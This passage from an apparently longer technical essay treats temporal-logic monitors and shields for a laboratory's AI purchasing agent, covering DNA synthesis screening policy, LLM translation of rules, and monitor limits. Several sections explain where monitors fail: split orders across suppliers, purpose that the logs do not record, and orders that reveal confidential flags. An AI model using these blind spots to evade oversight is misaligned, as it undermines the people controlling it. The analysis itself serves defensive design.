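| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
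| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday work. The team picked questions that had caused confusion in an earlier round, and the 2021 students were supposed to check only syntax, without tools for testing a formula's meaning. Still, the researchers got more than a quarter of the translations into LTL wrong.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was a missing G. One of the paper's examples is G(x → y) in place of G(x → G y), which is the form of R1. The laboratory's version of the mistake would be

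G(flag → ¬order)

This forbids an order only in the same step as the flag. If the log records only one event per step, no trace can violate it, so the laboratory could go years without an alarm and wrongly conclude that the prohibition was being followed.

In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 participants expressed compliance rules in LTL, in an event-processing language, and with ready-made specification patterns like those in Dwyer and colleagues' catalogue. The pattern-based versions were more often correct overall.

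### When a language model writes the formula

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

The models did worst, at 17%, on a short requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula allowed the override when neither condition applied but did not forbid it when one did. A laboratory that asks for "the agent may order unless the project has a flag" could likewise get a formula that permits orders before a flag but does not restrict orders after it. "No order after a flag" is safer to translate.

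Checking that a formula is grammatical catches few of these errors. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of grammatical formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to about 93%, but only about 40% had the right meaning. For *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% were grammatical and 27.8% had the right meaning.

Much of the difficulty is in matching each label to the right object or action. *GinSign* (2025) reports that earlier translation systems got the structure of operators right in 95–100% of cases. One of them, Lang2LTL, also tried to match the labels, and when this was counted its accuracy was 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue and 39% for a warehouse. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found the same weakness in three systems, the best of which got 46% to 60% of complete translations right. These tests used different rules and mostly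 older or smaller models, so they do not show what current models can do. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a fixed list of labels, which a laboratory with a working labelling function already has.

The choice of model to write the specification matters even when a program tests the formulas against example traces, as in *MENTOR*'s translation loop. On the operations manual, the Qwen3 agent had a 68% chance of succeeding in all three runs when GPT-5.5 wrote the specification, 64% with Claude Opus 5 and 34% with Claude Sonnet.

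People who know no logic can write test traces too. For R1, "order, flag" should pass, while "flag, order" and "flag, report, order" should fail. The version with the missing G passes all three, including the two that should fail. The third trace also catches a formula that bans orders only in the step right after a flag. For R2, a trace in which nothing happens should pass, but it fails if the author wrote the strong "until" by mistake.

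## Laboratory and purchasing rules that fit the templates

Test traces are easy to write for R1 and R2 because the laboratory chose both rules. Rules from legislators, agencies and safety managers take more interpretation because they rarely specify what counts as an event or when a ban ends. Some of the clearest public examples concern synthetic DNA and RNA (together, *nucleic acids*), which companies make to order and laboratories can make on benchtop machines. To prevent misuse, suppliers *screen* orders by comparing each requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern. They also check who the customer is.

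### The current law on synthesis screening

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department (HHS). An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework.

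The replacement came on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must do four things:

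- send its orders through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The new policy applies to buyers through their funding. S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would instead bind every provider that sells to people in the United States. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the Commerce Department would have to issue regulations within a year of enactment, and providers would face audits and random adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31, 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Neither bill is law, and if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

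Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects US market-access rules to push foreign suppliers towards screening too. For California, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists a 2022 law and a supplier list that the state's two public university systems maintain.

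A filter that checks each order separately can enforce the duty to buy only from listed suppliers, so the duty needs no temporal logic. The rule is G(order → listed), where "listed" is true when the chosen supplier is on the public list. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that HHS maintains this list with the agriculture department. The filter needs an up-to-date copy of the list but no memory of earlier orders, whereas the suppliers' own duties depend on history.

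### Screening and customer checks before release

Screening can prevent misuse only if it happens before the supplier releases the product. For every order x and customer c, the rule is a pair of precedence rules:

∀x ∀c ((¬release(x, c) W pass(x)) ∧ (¬release(x, c) W verify(c)))

The label is "pass" rather than "screened" because an order that fails screening has also been screened. A pass covers one order, while a verification covers every later order from the same customer, just as one approval covers every later order under R2. A supplier that wants a new identity check for each order would have to write verify(x, c).

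All three events are easy to log. The screener returns a result for each order, the supplier's staff or software completes the customer check, and the supplier controls the release. A shield in the supplier's shipping system can therefore block a release if either check is missing.

For benchtop machines, the new policy comes close to prescribing a shield. The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. In symbols, this is ∀x (¬start(x) W authorise(x)), and the machine can enforce it because starting a job is its own action. Earlier guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, only recommended that manufacturers identify sequences of concern before synthesis.

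Automated laboratories use the same template for equipment. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a protocol that handles an AI planner's request in fixed stages. The system logs the request, locks the equipment involved, simulates the operation, tests the result against safety limits, and only then lets the hardware move. It then confirms that the equipment reached the intended state. The paper's support comes mainly from existing systems that work in similar ways, so it is better evidence for the design than for how well the whole protocol performs.

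The lock is there because a simulation can go out of date. If another program moves a container after the test, the result no longer applies. Plain precedence would still permit the operation, so the rule needs "since":

G(execute(x) → (¬change S pass(x)))

Here "change" means that something else has altered the equipment. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) built a working version of such a gate at Google, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*. Their system, VERID, keeps a *digital twin*, a software model of the laboratory's containers, liquids and tools. It runs each block of commands on a copy of the twin before sending the block to the robot, and checks again at dispatch. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips spanning 72 mm into a trough 71.2 mm long. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips.

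VERID ran on real equipment, but only with food dye and water, so its checks on volumes and geometry have been tested physically and its checks on hazardous chemical combinations have not. A gate that would send synthesis protocols for biosecurity screening is still only planned.

### No further supply after a flag

Suppose a supplier has an unresolved concern about a customer and wants to stop supplying that customer until somebody settles it. The rule is the ban that a "clear" lifts, with a variable for the customer:

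∀c G(flag(c) → (¬supply(c) W clear(c)))

If the ban should be permanent, the formula becomes ∀c G(flag(c) → G ¬supply(c)), which is R1 with customers in place of the project. The supplier can log all three events itself, provided its staff record the outcome of each review in the system that handles shipments.

The penalties in the US policy follow a third version, in which the ban ends by the clock. A violation can make the offender ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. If G≤k φ means that φ is true now and at each of the next k steps, the rule is

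G(violation → G≤k ¬fund)

This penalty can also vary in scope, just as a ban can cover an item, a project or everything. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A funding agency that logs violations only under researchers' names would then need a second record of where each researcher works.

A laboratory robot already follows a rule of this kind. Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT*, gave a mobile robot cameras and a gas sensor to detect problems such as spills and badly capped vials. While the robot drives, an image classifier and the gas sensor watch continuously, and either can stop it. A vision-language model then classifies what the camera sees. If it judges the scene safe, the robot continues by itself. Otherwise the robot sends the image and sensor readings to a person and waits for the command "continue". In LTL, the rule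 is roughly

G(hazard → (¬move W (safe ∨ continue)))

In staged hazard scenarios during a chemistry workflow, the robot missed no hazards and raised no false alarms. Still, "safe" lifts the ban without human involvement, so an error by the vision-language model could set the robot moving again. A more cautious laboratory could delete "safe" from the formula and accept more interruptions.

### A second person must approve

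Ordinary financial control often requires that the person who requests a purchase is not the person who approves it, a principle known as separation of duties. R2 cannot express this, because its label "approve" doesn't record who approved. With variables for people, the rule is

∀x G(order(x) → ∃p ∃q (p ≠ q ∧ O request(x, p) ∧ O approve(x, q)))

The formula requires that, before the agent orders item x, one person has requested it and a different person has approved it. This assumes that each item has a single requester, because the formula still holds if two people request the same item and one of them also approves it.

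The version of the self-approval rule about orders works better than a direct ban, because the shield between the agent and the world can refuse an order. The direct ban, ∀x ∀p G(request(x, p) → G ¬approve(x, p)), is a not-succession rule, but the shield cannot enforce it because the approval is a person's act.

If the logic has no variables, the purchasing system can compare the two names and produce the label "independent_approve" only if they differ. R2 then keeps the same form, with the new label in place of "approve". This moves the comparison from the formula to the labelling function, which is reasonable because comparing two account names requires no judgement.

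Agents make it harder to say who the requester is. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey, a system in which an agent writes a complete plan and a person must approve it before any hardware moves. If the agent counts as the requester, the requester and approver always differ, even when the approver gave the agent the task. To prevent one person from making both decisions, the log should name the person the agent is working for.

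### Reports with a deadline

The US policy requires reports of flagged orders from two parties. Verified screeners report them directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns that remain unresolved. These are different rules:

Screener: G(flag → F≤k report)

Supplier: G(flag → F≤k (report ∨ clear))

If the supplier resolves a concern before the deadline, it has nothing left to report, but the screener has to report a concern even if it later turns out to be harmless. Using the first formula for both parties would therefore flag suppliers for violations they had not committed.

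NIST will set the timelines, so the value of k is not yet known. Whatever NIST chooses, the log must record the time as well as the flag and the report. The organisation that files the report can log all three, though a receipt from the authority would be better evidence that the report arrived.

Reporting is easier to guarantee than most duties because software can do it, whereas disposal needs a contractor to collect the material. If the form needs only the order number, the screening result and the time, the program can file the report itself when the flag appears.

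When meeting a deadline depends on people, a monitor can only record that they missed it. The 2025 executive order set a deadline for the new screening policy, and the White House missed it by 15 months. A monitor would have reported the violation on the first day but could not have shortened the delay.

The duty to keep records looks similar but is easier to enforce. "Keep each record for at least eight years" means that nobody may delete it during that time:

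∀r G(create(r) → G≤k ¬delete(r))

Deletion is an action, so a storage system can refuse it. The rule also supports the others, because a permanent ban is useless if the flag disappears from the log. The 24-hour memory of Amazon's policy engine would be far too short for a supplier's records.

### Totals under a cap

A laboratory may want to limit how often its agent orders an item, for example to three orders in any 30 days. A program can enforce this by storing the dates of the last three orders and allowing another only if the oldest was at least 30 days ago. If the limit applies to calendar months instead, the program needs only a count that resets to zero on the first of the month, but the agent could then place three orders at the end of one month and three more at the start of the next.

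To enforce a cap on amounts, the program needs the amount and date of every order. It adds up the amounts ordered in the period, including the proposed order, and refuses that order if the total exceeds the cap. The purchasing system can log this data if every order goes through it. Orders spread over several suppliers are harder to detect, and S. 3741 would require a privacy-preserving way to do so.

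Amounts in the laboratory are less certain than amounts on an invoice. In one of VERID's tests, concentrated dye stuck to the inside of the pipette tips and washed out later, so the wells received about 41% more dye than the commands specified. A total computed from the commands would have been too low until Delley and colleagues' agent found the cause with a controlled comparison. A cap on physical amounts therefore needs measurements or a margin for error.

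### Materials that must not meet

"Never combine these two materials" is an invariant. If the log lists the contents of each container c, the rule for materials a and b is

∀c G ¬(contains(c, a) ∧ contains(c, b))

The order in which the materials arrive makes no difference. Even so, a program that sees only actions needs memory to enforce the rule, because pouring b into a container is harmless unless a is already there. Written about actions, the invariant becomes

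∀c G(add(b, c) → ¬(¬empty(c) S add(a, c)))

together with the same formula with a and b exchanged. After a goes into the container, b may not follow until somebody empties it. This is a not-succession rule that an event can lift, with "add" in place of both the flag and the order and "empty" in place of the clear. The label "empty" should be narrow. For some materials, a container that still has residue in it should not count.

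A laboratory robot's controller can log these events because it issues the commands, but it cannot log what a person pours in by hand.

### LabGuard

Laboratories have many rules like this, mostly in manuals and safety sheets. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns these rules into runtime monitors. A language model first translates each sentence into a record with six fields: the type of constraint, the materials or objects involved, the condition to check, the actions to which it applies, the severity, and the response. In the paper's main example, the record for a sentence forbidding a mixture has a condition on the destination container, applies to pouring, transferring and mixing, and has "block" as its response.

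A compiler then selects a ready-made check for that type of constraint and fills in the details. It rejects records that are incomplete or refer to unknown materials. During the run, the monitors read the state of each container and can pass, modify or block the robot's next action. No language model is involved at that stage, so any translation error is already present before the robot starts, and a reviewer can look for it then.

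To train and test the translator, the team collected 203 rules from manuals, chemical safety references, official hazard statements and its own experts. Paraphrases brought the total to 812 examples, and five annotators checked each one. Only 80 of the examples, about 10%, concern sequence. The largest group, with 132, concerns incompatible materials, and another 24 concern container capacity, which limits a total. Other groups cover temperature, ventilation and protective equipment, where a monitor can often check the current state alone.

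The translator was better at deciding when a rule applies than at stating its condition. On rules from a source it had not seen in training, it scored 79.4 out of 100 on identifying the relevant actions, but reproduced the reference condition exactly in 23.1% of cases. The second figure somewhat understates its accuracy, because the scoring can mark a correct condition wrong if it is written in a different form.

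The paper's abstract states that LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from runs with monitors, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of adding monitors to a robot. The first set of runs used rules translated by an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, and the second used rules from LabGuard's full translator. A simple pattern-matching program with no language model reached 34.2%. Better translation helped, but nearly a quarter of episodes still contained an unsafe event.

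#### Replay and live tests

Yang, Ji and colleagues tested the compiled monitors in two ways. In *offline replay*, the monitors read 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. The results depended on who had translated the rules:

| Translation | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | Safe scenarios wrongly stopped, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard | 41 | 7 |
| Human reference labels | 54 | 4 |

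Even with the human labels, the monitors missed 16 unsafe scenarios because the library had no suitable type of check. Catching those requires new kinds of monitor. The gap between 41 and 54 comes from translation, so improving the language model can close it.

In the *live* tests, the monitors ran inside the control loop of a simulated robot, so a blocked action changed what happened next. A replayed script continues the same way whatever the monitor reports, so it cannot show whether the robot would find a safe alternative, get stuck or try something worse.

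The robot's average success rate rose on all 14 live tasks, by 0.6 to 13.4 percentage points, while the monitors changed fewer than 0.5% of its steps. The largest gains came on heating tasks, where results also varied by about 10 points between runs. The live tests suggest that the monitors did not hinder the robot's work. The tests are weaker evidence on safety, because the monitors themselves counted the violations and there was no comparable count for the robot without them.

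A separate pouring test did allow a comparison, because a program scored every run afterwards. With a robot controller that often failed, LabGuard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run and raised success from 10% to 40%. Much of the drop in violations came from a filter on the robot's speed and joint positions, which does not depend on translated laboratory rules and alone reduced violations to 0.9 per run. "Live" in this paper means running in a simulator, and it makes no claim about safety in a physical laboratory.

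### Eight events and five monitors

The laboratory's purchasing agent can run several of these rules together. Suppose it uses the following five:

- *Approval first*: ¬order W approve (R2)
- *Permanent ban*: G(flag → G ¬order) (R1)
- *Ban until cleared*: G(flag → (¬order W clear))
- *Prompt report*: G(flag → F≤2 report)
- *Cap*: at most two orders in the period, which covers all eight steps

In this trace, a reviewer raises a concern after the first order and later withdraws it. The table shows each monitor's state after every step:

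| Step | Event | Approval first | Permanent ban | Ban until cleared | Prompt report | Orders counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | satisfied | clean | clean | nothing due | 0 |
| 2 | order | satisfied | clean | clean | nothing due | 1 |
| 3 | flag | satisfied | flagged | flagged | due within 2 steps | 1 |
| 4 | receive | satisfied | flagged | flagged | due at next step | 1 |
| 5 | report | satisfied | flagged | flagged | nothing due | 1 |
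| 6 | clear | satisfied | flagged | clean | nothing due | 1 |
| 7 | order | satisfied | violated | clean | nothing due | 2 |
| 8 | dispose | satisfied | violated | clean | nothing due | 2 |

Only the permanent ban forbids the order at step 7. A laboratory would normally choose one of the two bans, and this trace is a good way to prompt that choice. After step 8, the cap forbids a third order under either ban.

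If the agent reports one step later, after the clear, the prompt-report monitor records a violation at step 5. The supplier's version of the duty would not be violated, because a clear also satisfies it and the reviewer withdraws the concern just in time.

The delivery at step 4 and the disposal at step 8 change none of the five states, except by using up a step before the deadline. Five event labels are enough for all five rules, but three of the rules depend on the flag, so missing that one label stops three monitors from reporting violations.

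### What the good fits have in common

The table sets out the main rules, with the events each one needs and how far anybody has put it into practice:

| Rule | Template and formula | Events to log | Who can log them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and verify before release | Precedence: ¬release(x, c) W pass(x), and the same with verify(c) | pass, verify, release | supplier, with the screener's results | US policy, full force in October 2027 |
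| No supply while a flag is open | Not-succession until cleared: G(flag(c) → (¬supply(c) W clear(c))) | flag, clear, supply | supplier | Veeramani and colleagues tested a similar rule on a robot |
| Requester and approver differ | Precedence with identities: G(order(x) → ∃p ∃q (p ≠ q ∧ O request(x, p) ∧ O approve(x, q))) | request, approve, order, with names | purchasing system | Osprey requires a person to approve the agent's plan |
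| Report by a deadline | Bounded duty: G(flag → F≤k report) | flag, report, time | screener or supplier | US policy, time limit still to come |
| Total under a cap | Bounded counter: sum over the period ≤ limit | orders with dates and amounts | purchasing system | LabGuard checks container capacity in simulation |
| Incompatible materials stay apart | Invariant: G ¬(contains(c, a) ∧ contains(c, b)) | add, empty | robot controller | simulation, and a physical gate tested with dye and water |

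These rules each need only a few event names, and each event leaves a definite record, such as a screening result, a shipment or a robot command. A person still has to make judgements, such as whether a customer is legitimate, but records each decision as "verify" or "flag" so that the monitor doesn't have to make it.

For each rule, a single organisation or program can also observe every relevant event. The supplier knows whether it screened an order before releasing it, and the purchasing system records who approved a request. That is why recordkeeping belongs with screening in these rules, and why GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from scientists and security experts, called for both to be mandatory. If one company held the approvals and another held the orders, the formula for R2 would be just as short, but neither company could run its monitor without the other's log.

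## Hazardous workflows that the templates miss

If the two companies shared their logs, they could enforce R2, the rule that approval must come before any order. But even a complete and correct log is not always enough to distinguish a harmful project from a legitimate one. Suppose two teams each get approval, order the same items, run the same experiments and dispose of what is left, but one wants to develop a treatment and the other wants to cause harm. If the event labels cover only those actions, the two traces have the same labels at every step.

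### Same labels, same verdict

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A temporal rule's verdict on a trace depends only on the sequence of event labels.
2. Some legitimate project and some hazardous project produce the same sequence.
3. Therefore no temporal rule over those labels permits the first project and forbids the second.

Let L(τ) be the label sequence of trace τ, and let C be the set of label sequences that the rule permits. If L(τ₁) = L(τ₂), then L(τ₁) is in C exactly when L(τ₂) is. Adding memory solved the same problem for filters that check single orders, but it doesn't help here because the monitor already has the whole history.

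Premise 1 is true by definition for LTL formulas, automata and reward machines. It also holds for machines with unlimited memory, since they read the same labels. Random checks do not get around it, because a rule that inspects 5% of projects is equally likely to inspect the legitimate project and the hazardous one. The prospect of an inspection may still deter someone.

Premise 2 depends on which labels the laboratory uses, and it only has to be true up to the last moment when blocking would help. If the labels differ only after the harmful act, a monitor can report the hazardous project but a shield cannot stop it. Until then, the legitimate project has the same labels, so a rule that permits it cannot treat the shared beginning as a bad prefix.

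*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) studies this problem for medical records, which US law lets hospital staff use only for purposes such as treatment. In its example, a hospital doctor takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice that the doctor owns. If the X-ray already showed what was wrong, sending the record did nothing for the treatment, and an auditor can conclude that the doctor broke the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral was the best way to reach a diagnosis. A doctor who cared only about the fee could have made the same referral, so the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the doctor broke the rule.

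Their method generalises this. The auditor models the work as a Markov decision process whose reward measures how well the permitted purpose is served, and computes every way somebody planning optimally for that purpose might act. If the logged actions match none of these, the person broke the rule. If they match one, the auditor learns only that the person acted as if complying, and Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove more.

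A laboratory could use the method to find purchases that a project's declared goal does not explain. But it needs a good model of the research, which is hard to build when nobody knows the outcome yet. It also assumes that teams plan optimally, so an honest team that buys something useless looks suspicious.

### Adding labels

The most natural reply to the argument is to add labels until the two projects differ. For example, a supplier could record the customer's credentials, employer and declared end use.

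This works only if the hazardous customer lacks the credentials and the label records more than the customer's own claims. Anyone can satisfy a label such as "declared a medical use" by declaring one. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium on workshops with suppliers, researchers and officials, notes that the evidence customers offer of their legitimacy varies greatly in quality and detail. It suggests involving biosafety staff at the customer's institution, or issuing certificates in advance to trusted customers.

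Confirmation from an institution is harder to fake than a declaration, so fewer hazardous projects should receive the same labels as legitimate ones. Some still will, because a qualified employee with a real project can also have a harmful purpose.

### The cost of forbidding both

The laboratory or supplier could instead accept the conclusion and forbid both projects. The cost depends on how many legitimate projects share their labels with hazardous ones. Take some invented figures: a million workflows, of which ten are hazardous, and a rule that catches all ten but also stops 1% of the rest. It stops

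0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

legitimate projects. Only about one in a thousand of the projects it stops is hazardous.

| Legitimate projects stopped by mistake | Number | Hazardous share of everything stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 50% |

Better engineering may not reduce the 1%. If 1% of legitimate workflows have the same labels as the ten hazardous ones, every rule that catches all ten also stops that 1%.

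Forbidding both is worthwhile only if preventing one hazardous project matters more than losing about 1,000 legitimate ones, which might be true if the hazard is a possible catastrophe. If only one workflow in the million is hazardous, the same rule blocks about 10,000 legitimate projects for each hazardous one it prevents.

Tests with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases can hide how many false alarms a screener would raise in practice. According to EBRC, NIST developed a screening test with 500 sequences of concern and 500 harmless ones, and its researchers proposed pass marks of 95% for the share of concerning sequences caught and 75% for overall accuracy. A screener that caught 475 of the concerning sequences could wrongly flag 225 of the harmless ones, or 45%, and still pass. At that rate, it would flag 450,000 of a million harmless orders. Actual screeners probably do much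 better on everyday orders, because the harmless test sequences all came from viruses and bacteria. But a supplier could not estimate from the pass marks alone how many customers' orders would be delayed.

### Sending the case to a person

A reviewer can get information that the labels leave out by telephoning the customer, reading the research plan and asking a colleague in the same field. The reviewer's decision then becomes a new label, such as "clear". This is the best of the three replies, but it is expensive.

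At two hours per review, the 10,010 stopped projects need about 20,000 hours, or 11 people working full time for a year. If the reviewers recognise nine of the ten hazardous projects and wrongly reject 2% of the legitimate ones, one hazardous project goes ahead and about 200 legitimate projects are lost instead of 10,000. Reviewers who see a hazardous project only once in a thousand files may become careless, which would raise both figures.

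### What the monitor lacks

Purpose is only one of the things that may be missing from a monitor's input. The repair depends on which one it is:

| Missing | Example | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose | Two teams buy the same items for different ends | Independent confirmation, expert review | A longer formula over the same labels |
| A single record | A customer buys from several suppliers | Shared records | A more elaborate formula at one supplier |
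| The runs that did not happen | Orders reveal a confidential flag | A logic that compares runs, analysis of the agent before use | Merging the logs |
| The harmful outcome | A person misuses what the agent found | Review beforehand, control of earlier steps | More detailed logs of the agent's calls |
| A complete list of dangers | Nobody knows yet that two items are dangerous together | Updated lists, expert review | A more expressive logic |
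| A line between safe and unsafe | Many small risks add up | Risk scores with human review | A separate yes-or-no check on each step |

### Records in several hands

Suppose a laboratory may buy at most 10 units of some item, and it orders 4 units from each of three suppliers. The total of 12 exceeds the limit, but each supplier's log contains only one order for 4 units. That log would be the same if the laboratory had bought nothing elsewhere, so the same-labels argument applies to each supplier separately.

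Without shared records, 20 suppliers can guarantee that a customer buys no more than 10 units in total only if they lower their own limits to an average of half a unit or less per customer. Limits that low would turn away nearly every honest customer.

The problem is well known in DNA synthesis. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that customers can divide an order among suppliers because screening evaluates individual orders "rather than aggregate intent". Participants in EBRC's workshops accepted the concern as valid but gave it low priority. Pooling every company's orders would be difficult, and customers expect confidentiality.

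Once the records are merged, the cap is an ordinary safety property. The merged trace contains all three orders, the third completes a bad prefix, and a shield monitoring the trace can block that order. For this to work, the merged system has to link each customer's accounts, include every supplier and receive each order before it ships.

Rules about sequence also depend on accurate clocks. If an approval in one log and an order in another happen a minute apart, and the clocks differ by two minutes, the merged trace can reverse them. Caps on a running total avoid most of this problem because they depend on the amounts, not which order came first.

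Weathers recommends a federal database or a shared reporting platform. Only federal agencies, or a body acting for them, would see the combined customer data. Cryptographic methods would allow searches for patterns without revealing one supplier's customers to another. Weathers does not test this proposal in the paper.

Investigators can also merge logs later, using the records that the new US policy requires suppliers to keep. The open letter published by GEN argues that such records would let investigators trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious, and that people who know this are less likely to attempt misuse. This deterrence may be valuable, but the records don't block any orders.

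Records can also be split within one laboratory. One agent may receive the flag while another places the orders, or a single agent may start a new session with an empty history. The laboratory can fix this itself by keeping one log for all its agents and accounts. The Frontier Model Forum considers the wider problem harder, because some risks come from how agents combine different organisations' tools and services, and no organisation can manage those risks alone.

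### Rules that compare possible runs

Merging records does not help with some rules that involve several traces. Suppose a reviewer's concern is confidential, and the laboratory does not want its supplier to learn about it from the agent's orders. Suppose also that there are three simple agents, and that in every run either no flag arrives or one arrives at step 3.

| Agent | Orders if no flag arrives | Orders if a flag arrives | Obeys R1? | Reveals the flag? |
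|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | steps 2 and 4 | step 2 | yes | yes |
| Cautious | step 2 | step 2 | yes | no |
| Heedless | steps 2 and 4 | steps 2 and 4 | no | no |

A supplier that knows how the responsive agent works can infer from the missing second order that there was a flag. The other two agents place the same orders with or without a flag, so their orders don't reveal one.

A rule applied to one trace at a time cannot express "do not reveal the flag". Such a rule would have to permit the cautious agent, and therefore the trace with a flag and one order. It would also have to permit the heedless agent, and therefore the trace with no flag and two orders. The responsive agent produces only those two traces, so the rule would permit it too, even though its orders reveal the flag.

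Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced a name and a theory for such requirements. A trace property P is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of the system's traces is in P. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of traces T is one of those sets:

trace property: T ⊆ P

hyperproperty: T ∈ H

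R1 is a trace property. The confidentiality rule is a hyperproperty, a form of *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what the public can observe. LTL cannot express it, because an LTL formula describes a single trace. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) presents HyperLTL, which adds variables for whole traces. A simple version of noninterference, which *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) uses as an example, is

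∀π ∀π′ (G same_public_inputs(π, π′) → G same_public_outputs(π, π′))

Any two traces with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. Here the flag is a secret input and the orders are public outputs.

Of the three agents, only the cautious one satisfies both this rule and R1, because it gives up its second order in every run, even when nobody has raised a concern. A laboratory that wants both a ban after a flag and complete secrecy about flags has to accept this restriction.

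#### Why a purchasing cap is different

Existing records are enough to prove that a cap across several accounts was violated, although checking the cap also seems to involve comparing traces if each account's record counts as a trace. With a cap of 10 and orders in whole units, the records of at most 11 accounts are enough to prove any violation, since each account that ordered adds at least one unit.

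Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if every violation can be shown with at most k finite traces. They proved that any such rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a system that runs k copies of the original side by side. In their example, a secret is divided into k shares, and the system must not output all k across its runs. Merging accounts applies the same idea to purchasing.

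Other rules require events in one log to match events in another. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) gives an example in which, whenever an event appears in one trace, it must appear in another trace at the same step. The first of three traces contains the event at every step, but the other two lack it at step 1, so the rule fails there. A laboratory could use such a rule to check its own delivery log against the carrier's, since finding a mismatch requires both logs.

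Noninterference compares an actual run with the run that would have happened if the secret had been different. The merged log records only runs that took place, so it may not contain the second one. Two recorded runs can expose a leak if they have the same public inputs and different orders, but no number of matching runs proves that the agent doesn't leak the secret.

The laboratory can test an agent by replaying the same messages with and without a flag. Engineers can check a conventional program more thoroughly with *self-composition*, which combines two copies of the program into one system and checks them together (*Verifying Hyperliveness*, 2020). This is much harder for an agent built on a language model. An agent that acts partly at random may also place different orders even when it leaks nothing.

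*Generalized noninterference* allows for randomness. It requires that for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. *Verifying Hyperliveness* classifies this as a *hyperliveness* property, the counterpart of liveness for sets of traces. No finite collection of observed runs can prove a violation, because the missing third run might still occur. Monitoring therefore has the same difficulty as with R3, even if the laboratory keeps every log.

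The rule "in each run, the agent disposes of deliveries within five days on average" is a trace property, but it becomes a hyperproperty if the average is taken across all runs. Clarkson and Schneider make this distinction for response times, and classify the second kind of rule as hyperliveness because adding runs with quick responses can always bring the average down.

### Harm through knowledge or a human act

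In some research, the danger is in what somebody learns. The laboratory can forbid publication once a result turns out to be hazardous:

G(hazardous_result → G ¬publish)

This is a not-succession rule, and a shield can enforce it because publishing is an action. But somebody has to recognise the result as hazardous first, and even if a reviewer labels every result correctly, the agent and everyone with access to its files may have read it by then.

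Noninterference is stricter because it requires published reports to be the same whatever the restricted results were, which also rules out hints and partial disclosures. But it only limits who else learns the results. To keep the laboratory itself from obtaining them, an expert has to judge the experiment before it runs, based on what it might show.

A person may also carry out the last step, where no log records it. An agent can complete a permitted analysis and give the findings to someone who then uses them elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an AI system may tell a person how to use a biological tool, as well as operate the tool itself. If the person does the work, the agent's trace ends with the advice.

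More detailed logging of the agent's tool calls will not reveal what the person does. The laboratory can add labels from the physical world, such as stock counts and equipment access, or place its controls on an earlier step that it can still block. For higher-risk workflows, the Forum suggests access restrictions, additional authorisation, logging and human review. It also points to later safeguards, such as DNA synthesis screening, that make misuse less likely to succeed.

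These controls will not cover all of the risk. Commenting on the new US policy in a Chinese news report (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

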